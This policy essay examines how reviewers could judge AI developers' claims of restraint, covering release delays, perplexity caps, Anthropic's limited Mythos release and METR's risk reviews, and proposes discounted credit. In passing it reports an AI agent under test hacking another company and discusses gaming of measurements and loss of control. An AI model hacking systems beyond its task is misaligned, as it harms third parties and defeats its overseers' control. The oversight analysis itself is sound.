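A delay can be measured only against a planned date. Suppose a developer planned to release a model on 1 March and released it on 1 June, but the data centre it needed opened on 1 May. Caution accounts for at most one of the three months. Recent statements are too vague for this kind of calculation. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies thought their strongest internal models could not be safely released. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that it may slow down or hold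 back. Without planned dates, a reviewer couldn't later tell whether either company had delayed a release.

OpenAI was more specific about its pause in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also estimated that new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A reviewer with access to the training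 logs could check the length of the pause and the 20% estimate.

The cause of the slowdown is harder to check. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) links it to an incident in July, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company. OpenAI also cites the incident, though it says Astra wasn't involved. Any company in that position would have good reason to stop and repair its systems, if only to avoid being sued.

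Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the slowdown on Astra. Whether the slowdown was additional then depends on which commitment is under review. If reviewers are assessing the framework, which OpenAI first published in 2023, all of the slowdown may be additional, because the framework was meant to produce slowdowns like this one. If they are assessing whether OpenAI did anything new in August, whatever the framework already required is not additional.

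Outsiders can observe even less about models kept for internal use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, identifies three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, in charts that Anthropic published in December. The November model scores well above the company's best public model. It was only a few weeks old and may have been unfinished. That explanation is weaker for the August model, although Anthropic may have skipped it because a better one was coming. A developer can also use an internal model to speed up its own research, so withholding the model from release may not slow development at all.

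### Caps on training

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower is better, so a limit of 8.5 would bar developers from training a model that scores below that. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

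Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. As an example of how much the measure can miss, Lorica cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

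A developer could also manipulate the measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but subtler versions may exist. Suppose a developer makes its model give the right word a thousandth of the probability it should in 1% of cases. Because perplexity is a geometric average, it rises by a factor of 1,000^0.01, or about 1.07. A model with a true perplexity of 8 would then measure about 8.6 and meet the required minimum of 8.5, while predicting the other 99% of words as well as before. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

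Even if a developer honestly keeps to a cap, it may only postpone progress. If researchers keep finding better methods while the cap is in force, the developer can use them all at once when it ends. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because a temporary delay gives more time for safety work. Their support is conditional on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and Pachocki's post didn't name one.

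A cap can also be too loose to change what a developer does. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic had promised in January to stay below 10^26, it could have kept that promise for most of its releases without changing anything. A reviewer who knew only the published limit might have credited the company with considerable restraint.

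### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was "strikingly capable" of identifying and exploiting such weaknesses. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card and announced no plans for a commercial release. It had never before published a model card without also selling the model.

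On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with Fable 5 or asking it about sensitive biology. At the same time, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, for organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview.

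The case therefore contains two claims of restraint. The public waited 63 days for a model of this class, and Anthropic has kept its full hacking abilities from the public ever since. The rival explanations are much weaker for the second claim. Anthropic states in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its product page for the restricted model of November 2026, that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Since Anthropic already serves that model to everyone, neither scarce computing power nor an unfinished product can easily explain why it blocks certain uses, though fear of lawsuits still could.

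The law also restricted access more directly. The same page lists an announcement that Mythos 5 was unavailable, and a later one that export controls had been lifted and access restored for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A reviewer totalling the time that Anthropic limited access would have to exclude any period when the government required the limits.

#### What outsiders could check

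Some people doubted at first that Claude Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic said. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped", since the company was describing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Some outsiders did evaluate it, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

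In June the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The analysis combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Finding weaknesses is a separate skill, and the evidence for a leap there was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for the model, so the organisations may have found more because they were searching much harder. Epoch AI also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, for whom Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false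 alarms. Measuring the model's contribution would require knowing what older models could have found with the same money, which is another counterfactual.

So outsiders confirmed about half of the stated reason. The seven-month lead also roughly indicates how long the restriction could have mattered. If other developers kept to the trend, they would have had models this good at exploiting weaknesses by about November 2026, though the date could fall anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027.

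#### What nobody outside Anthropic knows

None of this shows whether Anthropic would have released Mythos Preview in April if it had thought the model harmless. The company may not have had the computing power to serve a large new model to the public. The $100 million in credits suggests it had some to spare, but serving a few dozen organisations takes far less than serving millions of customers. The product may also have needed work. If ordinary preparation would have taken six weeks anyway, caution accounts for 21 of the 63 days. The restricted launch also brought publicity, which the sceptic in Marcus compared to planting seeds in a "hype garden".

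Some of the delay was probably additional, because the safeguards Anthropic added before the June release address the same dangers it had named in April, but how much is unknown. The most useful evidence would be a launch plan written before the company saw the hacking results, and its forecast of available computing power for April. The CDM asked for similar proof from project developers who claimed credits for early periods, and most couldn't supply it.

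### Who judges AI commitments now

The White House (2023) secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and eight more that September. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, which had reached its third edition by winter 2025. Under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023, developers answer a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews the risk report Anthropic released that August.

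| Review | Who judges | Evidence | Scale | Does it ask what the developer would have done anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Academic researchers | What companies disclose publicly | Percentage | No |
| AI Safety Index | A panel of outside experts | Public documents and a survey of the companies | Letter grades | No |
| Hiroshima process | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers | Developers' own answers | None | No |
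| METR's October review | Three METR staff | Anthropic's internal risk report | A verbal judgment of the risk | No |

The White House scores don't account for whether a company would have acted without making a commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. One of its commitments was to encourage outsiders to find and report security flaws, but it had started paying people to do that in April 2023, three months before it signed. A score based on conduct treats that programme the same as one started because of the promise. The commitments also cover matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and none requires a company to hold a model back. A 244-page model card could therefore raise a developer's score, while the decision not to release the model would count for little.

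Public evidence can also miss precautions that companies don't disclose. The 16 companies averaged only 17% on protecting their models' weights (the files someone would need to steal to copy a model), but some of them may have had good security and chosen not to describe it.

The AI Safety Index uses a wider set of evidence and covers six areas, from current harms to governance. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, in the winter 2025 edition. An overall grade is useful for comparing companies but is almost no help in judging a particular claim of restraint. The Hiroshima answers can be more specific because developers describe in their own words how they manage risks, though they also choose what to leave out.

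METR comes closest to separating a developer's effort from its circumstances. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A pass-fail verdict would have recorded their agreement without these reasons and reservations. They didn't ask which safeguards Anthropic would have adopted without its commitments, as that wasn't their task.

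Models that a developer holds back are harder to judge because they have no record of public use. In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

### More access and more redaction

METR wrote the October review from Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. Reviewers' access has since improved. 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff can use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their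 risk analysis.

A developer under review can still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's conclusions instead of Anthropic's.

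The extra access led to a disagreement that outsiders could hardly have reached on their own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Reviewers who check a developer against its current policy also need to ask whether that policy has changed.

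Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measurements that would help reviewers assess claims of restraint: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it wants evaluators from several organisations to monitor these from inside the company. If a developer said it had postponed a training run for safety, evaluators could use the computing figures to check whether it was simply short of free chips.

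### Review across borders

No international body examines AI developers' claims the way UN teams examined national inventories. The nearest equivalent is cooperation between government institutes, several of which have tested models together. AISI, a British government institute, evaluated Mythos Preview, an American company's model. But these institutes mostly measure what a model can do, and they depend on developers for early access.

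The companies' newest joint promise is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it includes independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals, so the board might one day have a common limit to enforce.

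*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's proposal for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement between countries that Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China as well as the United States, so the compact could reach developers that the American accord doesn't.

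Independent checks could cover claims of restraint if governments gave the checkers access to developers' release plans and records of computing power. Britain is unlikely to soon have its own legal power to demand this information, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Until some government passes a law requiring access, the checkers would see only what developers agreed to show them.

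## Explicit discounts or pass-fail verdicts for AI restraint

An AI developer promises to wait twelve months before releasing a model but releases it after nine. Without the promise it would have waited one month, so the broken promise still delayed the release by eight months. A competitor promises to wait one month and does, but its promise caused no delay because it needed that month anyway to finish the product.

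Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether a developer kept its promise and how much the promise changed the developer's behavior. The first question suits a pass-fail verdict, because reviewers only have to compare the promise with the release date. The second depends on what the developer would have done without the promise, so its answer is the only one to consider discounting.

### Easy promises and high scores

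Political scientists argued over the same distinction in the 1990s, after several scholars found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. They compared the scholars to a school board member who attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and in a rival district that hasn't cut its support for music. She hears about as many mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

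Their own measure, the depth of cooperation, is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties are harder to enforce. In their model of two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. An AI agreement with weak penalties might therefore have excellent compliance because it required very little.

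Wang and colleagues report that companies averaged 92% on the White House commitment to mark the origin of AI-generated audio and images, their best result on any of the commitments. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks, in many cases because they didn't make audio or image models. All the companies also got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway.

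Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. This is close to asking for evidence of additionality, but they don't propose giving partial credit for a claim.

When nobody has a good estimate of the counterfactual, Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation when the states signed, or the trend until then. They call both crude. The trend is especially unreliable for AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

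Suppose a developer on the same path promised in February 2026 to slow down, and its loss fell by 0.06 over the next nine months. The old trend predicts a fall of about 0.017, so the developer seems to have sped up. But measured against the new trend, which predicts a fall of 0.117, the developer seems to have halved its pace. A reviewer who fixed the baseline in February would have used the old trend and given the developer no credit.

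A record of the starting point is easier to get than evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic published a snapshot of its three proposed measurements and said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. Later reviewers could compare new figures with that snapshot, but they would still have to judge whether any shift would have happened anyway.

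### A six-month delay under different rules

In an invented case, a developer reports that it delayed a model by six months for safety reasons. Reviewers confirm the six months. After looking at the evidence, they think there is a 45% chance that it would have waited six months anyway, a 35% chance that it would have waited three months, and a 20% chance that it would have released the model at once. The additional delay is then zero, three or six months, and its expected value is

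0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.20 × 6 = 2.25 months

This is a crediting rate of 37.5%, or a discount of 62.5%. Other reasonable rules give very different results from the same probabilities. The last column shows the results if the reviewers move six percentage points from "three months anyway" to "six months anyway".

| Rule | Months credited at 45%, 35%, 20% | Months credited at 51%, 29%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
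| Credit the 25th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| Credit the expected delay | 2.25 | 2.07 |
| Credit the median | 3 | 0 |
| Credit everything if any of the delay was probably additional | 6 | 0 |

The cautious rule gives no credit because the lowest 45% of outcomes are all zero. By the earlier formula for choosing a percentile, this is right for anyone who thinks overstating the delay is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as understating it. The pass-fail test gives credit for all six months because there is a 55% chance that at least some of the delay was additional. The developer would have failed if the test had required the whole delay to be probably additional, since the chance of that is only 20%.

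The importance of these differences depends on what the credited months are used for. A false entry on a public scorecard does limited harm, because safety researchers had six extra months with the model whatever the reason for the delay. But suppose another government has agreed to hold back its own developers by one month for every month credited. If six months are credited, that government would give up 3.75 months more than the promise probably gained it, so it would have good reason to object.

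### How a review could work

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for explicit discounts on AI restraint, so the idea is an inference from carbon crediting and emissions review. The nearest proposals from people who work on AI would set binding limits on developers or have auditors verify how developers use their computing power.

A review panel could first rule on compliance and then sort the claim into one of several published classes of evidence, each with a default crediting rate. The rates below are invented, and a real panel would have to defend its own.

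| Evidence that the developer would have released sooner | Default crediting rate | Credit for a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's announcement alone | 0% | 0 months |
| Public evidence of an earlier launch date | 20% | 1.2 months |
| An internal launch plan that predates the safety concern, with records showing that the developer could have carried it out | 75% | 4.5 months |

If the developer in the invented case had only a publicly announced launch date, it would start with 1.2 months of credit. It could then show the panel its internal messages and its forecasts of computing power. If these led the panel to assign probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%, the credit would rise to 2.25 months.

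The carbon regime that Ruan and colleagues propose is a precedent for the published classes, default rates and regular updates. Their work also suggests comparing what a developer tells different audiences. Carbon developers have a reason to tell investors that a project will earn a high return and regulators that it will earn a low one. An AI developer might similarly tell investors that a chip shortage delayed a launch and tell reviewers that it delayed the launch out of caution, so a panel should ask for both accounts.

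The Kyoto Protocol offers precedents for letting the party under review supply better evidence. Reviewers gave countries time to correct their figures before adjusting them. The decisions reported by the UNFCCC also let a country request a different limit on forest growth, based on its own data, if it did so at least two years before the first target period began. A deadline matters for AI too, because a developer that could reopen its case indefinitely might wait for a friendlier panel.

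The classes must also remain reliable when developers know what they reward. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to define research that makes AI more capable so that governments or companies can restrict it, and they expect companies to relabel work to escape the restriction. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. A panel could likewise put a doubtful document in the lower class. An ambitious launch date on a slide wouldn't count as a launch plan unless the company had assigned staff and chips to the launch.

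The panel would then publish its reasons, including its probabilities and what would have changed them. Developers will want to keep some of the evidence secret. When METR studied Anthropic's research, it accepted redactions but kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. An international panel would need at least that right, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether a figure like 2.25 months was well supported or a guess.

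Every year or two, the panel would revise the default rates for new claims. It would leave the rates for older claims unchanged unless evidence emerged that a developer had misled it. Michaelowa's proposal to reset the CDM's discount every year is a partial precedent, though it would also have changed the rate for existing projects.

No precedent combines these steps for something a developer chose not to do. Governments would be even harder to review. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how countries could make credible commitments about their use of powerful AI, lists several open technical problems. One is how countries could prove to each other that their AI systems have the properties they claim.

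### What partial credit would improve

A pass-fail test gives developers little reason to share evidence once they expect to pass. In the invented case, the developer already gets credit for all six months, so sharing another internal document can only hurt it. Under a discount, a document that shifted 15 percentage points of probability from "six months anyway" to "released at once" would add 0.9 months of credit.

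Sharing evidence has a downside for developers. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Jakub Pachocki wrote, in the post that Mowshowitz quotes, that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Partial credit could help make up for that. But OpenAI published its figures without any such reward, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's, so some disclosure will probably happen anyway. Developers also have an obvious reason to share only what helps them. The panel can limit this selective sharing by asking for specific records and keeping the default rate low when a developer refuses.

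Discounts also make doubt visible. In the invented case, a verdict of "additional" would hide a 45% chance that the promise changed nothing. However, different situations can produce the same discounted figure. A 37.5% chance of six additional months and a 62.5% chance of none would also give 2.25 months. The panel should therefore publish the probabilities along with the result.

The strongest argument for discounts is probably that they lower the stakes of small disagreements. A difference of six percentage points changed the pass-fail result from six months to zero, but changed the expected delay by less than a week. With discounts, developers would have less reason to hire lawyers to dispute those six points, and reviewers less reason to fear that one debatable judgment will decide the outcome.

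A graded rating or a range could keep much of this advantage without implying so much precision. Suppose reviewers can only estimate a 30% to 60% chance that a six-month wait would have happened anyway, and they divide the remaining probability between the other two possibilities in the same proportions as before. The expected additional delay is then between about 1.6 and 2.9 months. A government deciding how long to hold back its own developers could use the lower figure, while a researcher comparing policies might use the middle of the range.

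Grades are easier to read but bring back sharp boundaries. If "moderate restraint" starts at two months, a developer with 1.9 months will argue for the extra 0.1. People can also easily misread a letter grade when each agency uses its own scale, as carbon rating agencies do. A range in months seems better where the evidence supports one.

### What reviewers would be discounting

Carbon reviewers can discount tonnes because a tonne of emissions avoided by a wind farm has the same effect on the climate as one avoided by a cement plant. AI restraint has no such common unit. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" AI development means or how to do it.

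Existing proposals use several units. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability, which suggests counting months. A compute cap instead limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026, under the usernames elifland and romeo) compare such caps with rules that let companies use only models above a certain age for AI research. They find the choice between the two a close call, which is hard to turn into an exchange rate between percentages of compute and months of lag.

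Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company that pauses alone should be free to define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. That makes it easier to start a pause, since the company doesn't have to negotiate a common definition first. It also means reviewers couldn't add one company's paused months to another's.

Measuring capability directly doesn't solve the problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no unit of improvement like the degree, which always marks the same difference in temperature. If a developer withholds a model that scores ten points above its last one, discounting those points by 50% doesn't mean crediting the developer with holding back half the improvement. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own code, so its scores can't be compared with other developers' scores. Larsen and colleagues think a third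 party could easily produce a shared test. That would make the scores comparable, but a given drop in perplexity could still matter far more at one level than at another.

Some people convert limits on computing power into months of delay. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors check how companies divide their computing power. In a summary of the proposal under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the share for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. A panel that credited the company with twelve months would rely on their model of AI progress as well as the audit.

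An ordinary uncertainty deduction suits the audit itself. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, a cut of 46 percentage points. If the 6% means six points of total computing power, a cautious reviewer would credit 40 points, a discount of 13%.

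That deduction doesn't account for the counterfactual. In the same example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and a company with booming sales might have made that change anyway. If so, only about 14 of the 46 points would be additional.

Reviewers can do without a common unit if they judge each claim in its own terms, measuring a delay in months and a compute cap in percentage points. They would have to give up ranking by total restraint, which might not matter much. A government that wanted to trade its own cap for a rival's delay would still have to negotiate an exchange rate.

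### Too few cases to learn from

Ruan and colleagues had data on 1,614 similar wind farms but still had to assume what share was additional. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and each delay has its own causes. If reviewers judged that four of eight past delays were additional, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 16% to 84%. Applied to a claimed six-month delay, that range would be about one to five months.

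Even this assumes that the eight judgments were right. A panel that gives a 45% chance that a developer would have waited anyway will usually never find out whether it would have, so the panel can't check its percentages against outcomes over many cases, as a weather forecaster can. Court cases and former employees may occasionally reveal an old launch plan, but probably too rarely to train reviewers.

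General knowledge about the industry doesn't settle the default rate either. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If so, a company is unlikely to hold back a finished product without a serious reason, and a real delay is more likely to be additional. But the same pressure gives a company whose product is late a reason to call the delay restraint.

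Past behaviour may also be a poor guide to the next claim. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agree that AI development needs to slow down. A default rate based on delays that predate this agreement could be too low if they act on it, or too high if the agreement mainly makes "safety" a more popular explanation for ordinary delays.

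Defenders of discounts can answer that a pass-fail panel has the same eight cases, still has to decide whether the chance is above 50%, and can be just as wrong without anyone seeing how little it knew. That is a fair reply to people who prefer a verdict on additionality. It is less convincing against someone who would report compliance without judging the counterfactual. Where the evidence supports only "between one month and five", that approach may be more honest.

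### Pressure on reviewers and empty claims

A developer can get more credit without bribing anyone, because it controls most of the evidence and can often decide which reviewers to admit next year. If friendly conversations persuade reviewers to move ten percentage points of probability from "six months anyway" to "released at once", the credit in the invented case rises by 0.6 months, and nobody outside could show that the change was wrong. Reviewers with high access still have to use judgment. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

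Governments could push even harder, as the negotiations over Russia's forest limit suggest. The panel can protect itself by setting the default rates before it knows whose claims they will reduce, and by having each reviewer write down probabilities before discussing them. Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the reviewers.

Pass-fail judgments still require discretion. Wang and colleagues had two people independently score 480 yes-or-no items from public documents, and the two disagreed on nearly a quarter of them. A reviewer under pressure can also turn a narrow fail into a pass, which is worth far more to the developer than a few percentage points. But outsiders can more easily notice and challenge a changed verdict than a probability that has moved from 45% to 35%.

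Partial credit could also reward empty claims. Suppose the default rate for a bare announcement were 10% instead of zero. Twenty companies that could never have trained a leading model could each claim to have given up a year of training, and together they would receive 24 months of credit. The selection effect would make this worse, since heavy discounts would do little to deter companies that gave up nothing.

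Assessors should test for ability first. A company without the chips or the model had nothing to hold back, so it should get no credit for its claim. Excluding the twenty companies this way would take much less guesswork than judging their motives.

It wouldn't help with a leading developer that has mixed reasons. Thompson (2026) points out in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing may be sincere and still be strategically useful to the leading companies, because it would give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. A company can be honest about its safety concerns and still have commercial reasons strong enough that it would have slowed down without the promise. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the commercial reasons would have been enough on their own. In the invented case, they would factor the answer into the 45%, and the developer would lose credit without anyone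 having to accuse it of lying.

### When an average is the wrong measure

Suppose five developers promise not to train a model beyond a certain danger level until they can monitor it reliably. Four keep the promise and the fifth doesn't. Average compliance is 80%, but the dangerous model exists. Another project can make up for a missing tonne of carbon reductions, but the restraint of four AI developers can't offset the harm if the fifth loses control of its model.

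Averaging also fails for a single developer. If reviewers think there is a 90% chance that the developer stayed below the danger level, crediting it with 90% of a safe outcome would be meaningless, because it either stayed below that level or didn't. A 10% chance that it didn't may be far too high. Reviewers should ask for more evidence and, until they get it, report that the developer hasn't shown that it complied.

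Promises of this kind need a pass-fail verdict, and the panel should not let a developer offset a breach with months of credit earned elsewhere. A developer that delayed one model by six months and trained another past the danger level would receive 2.25 months of credit for the delay and a fail for the training.
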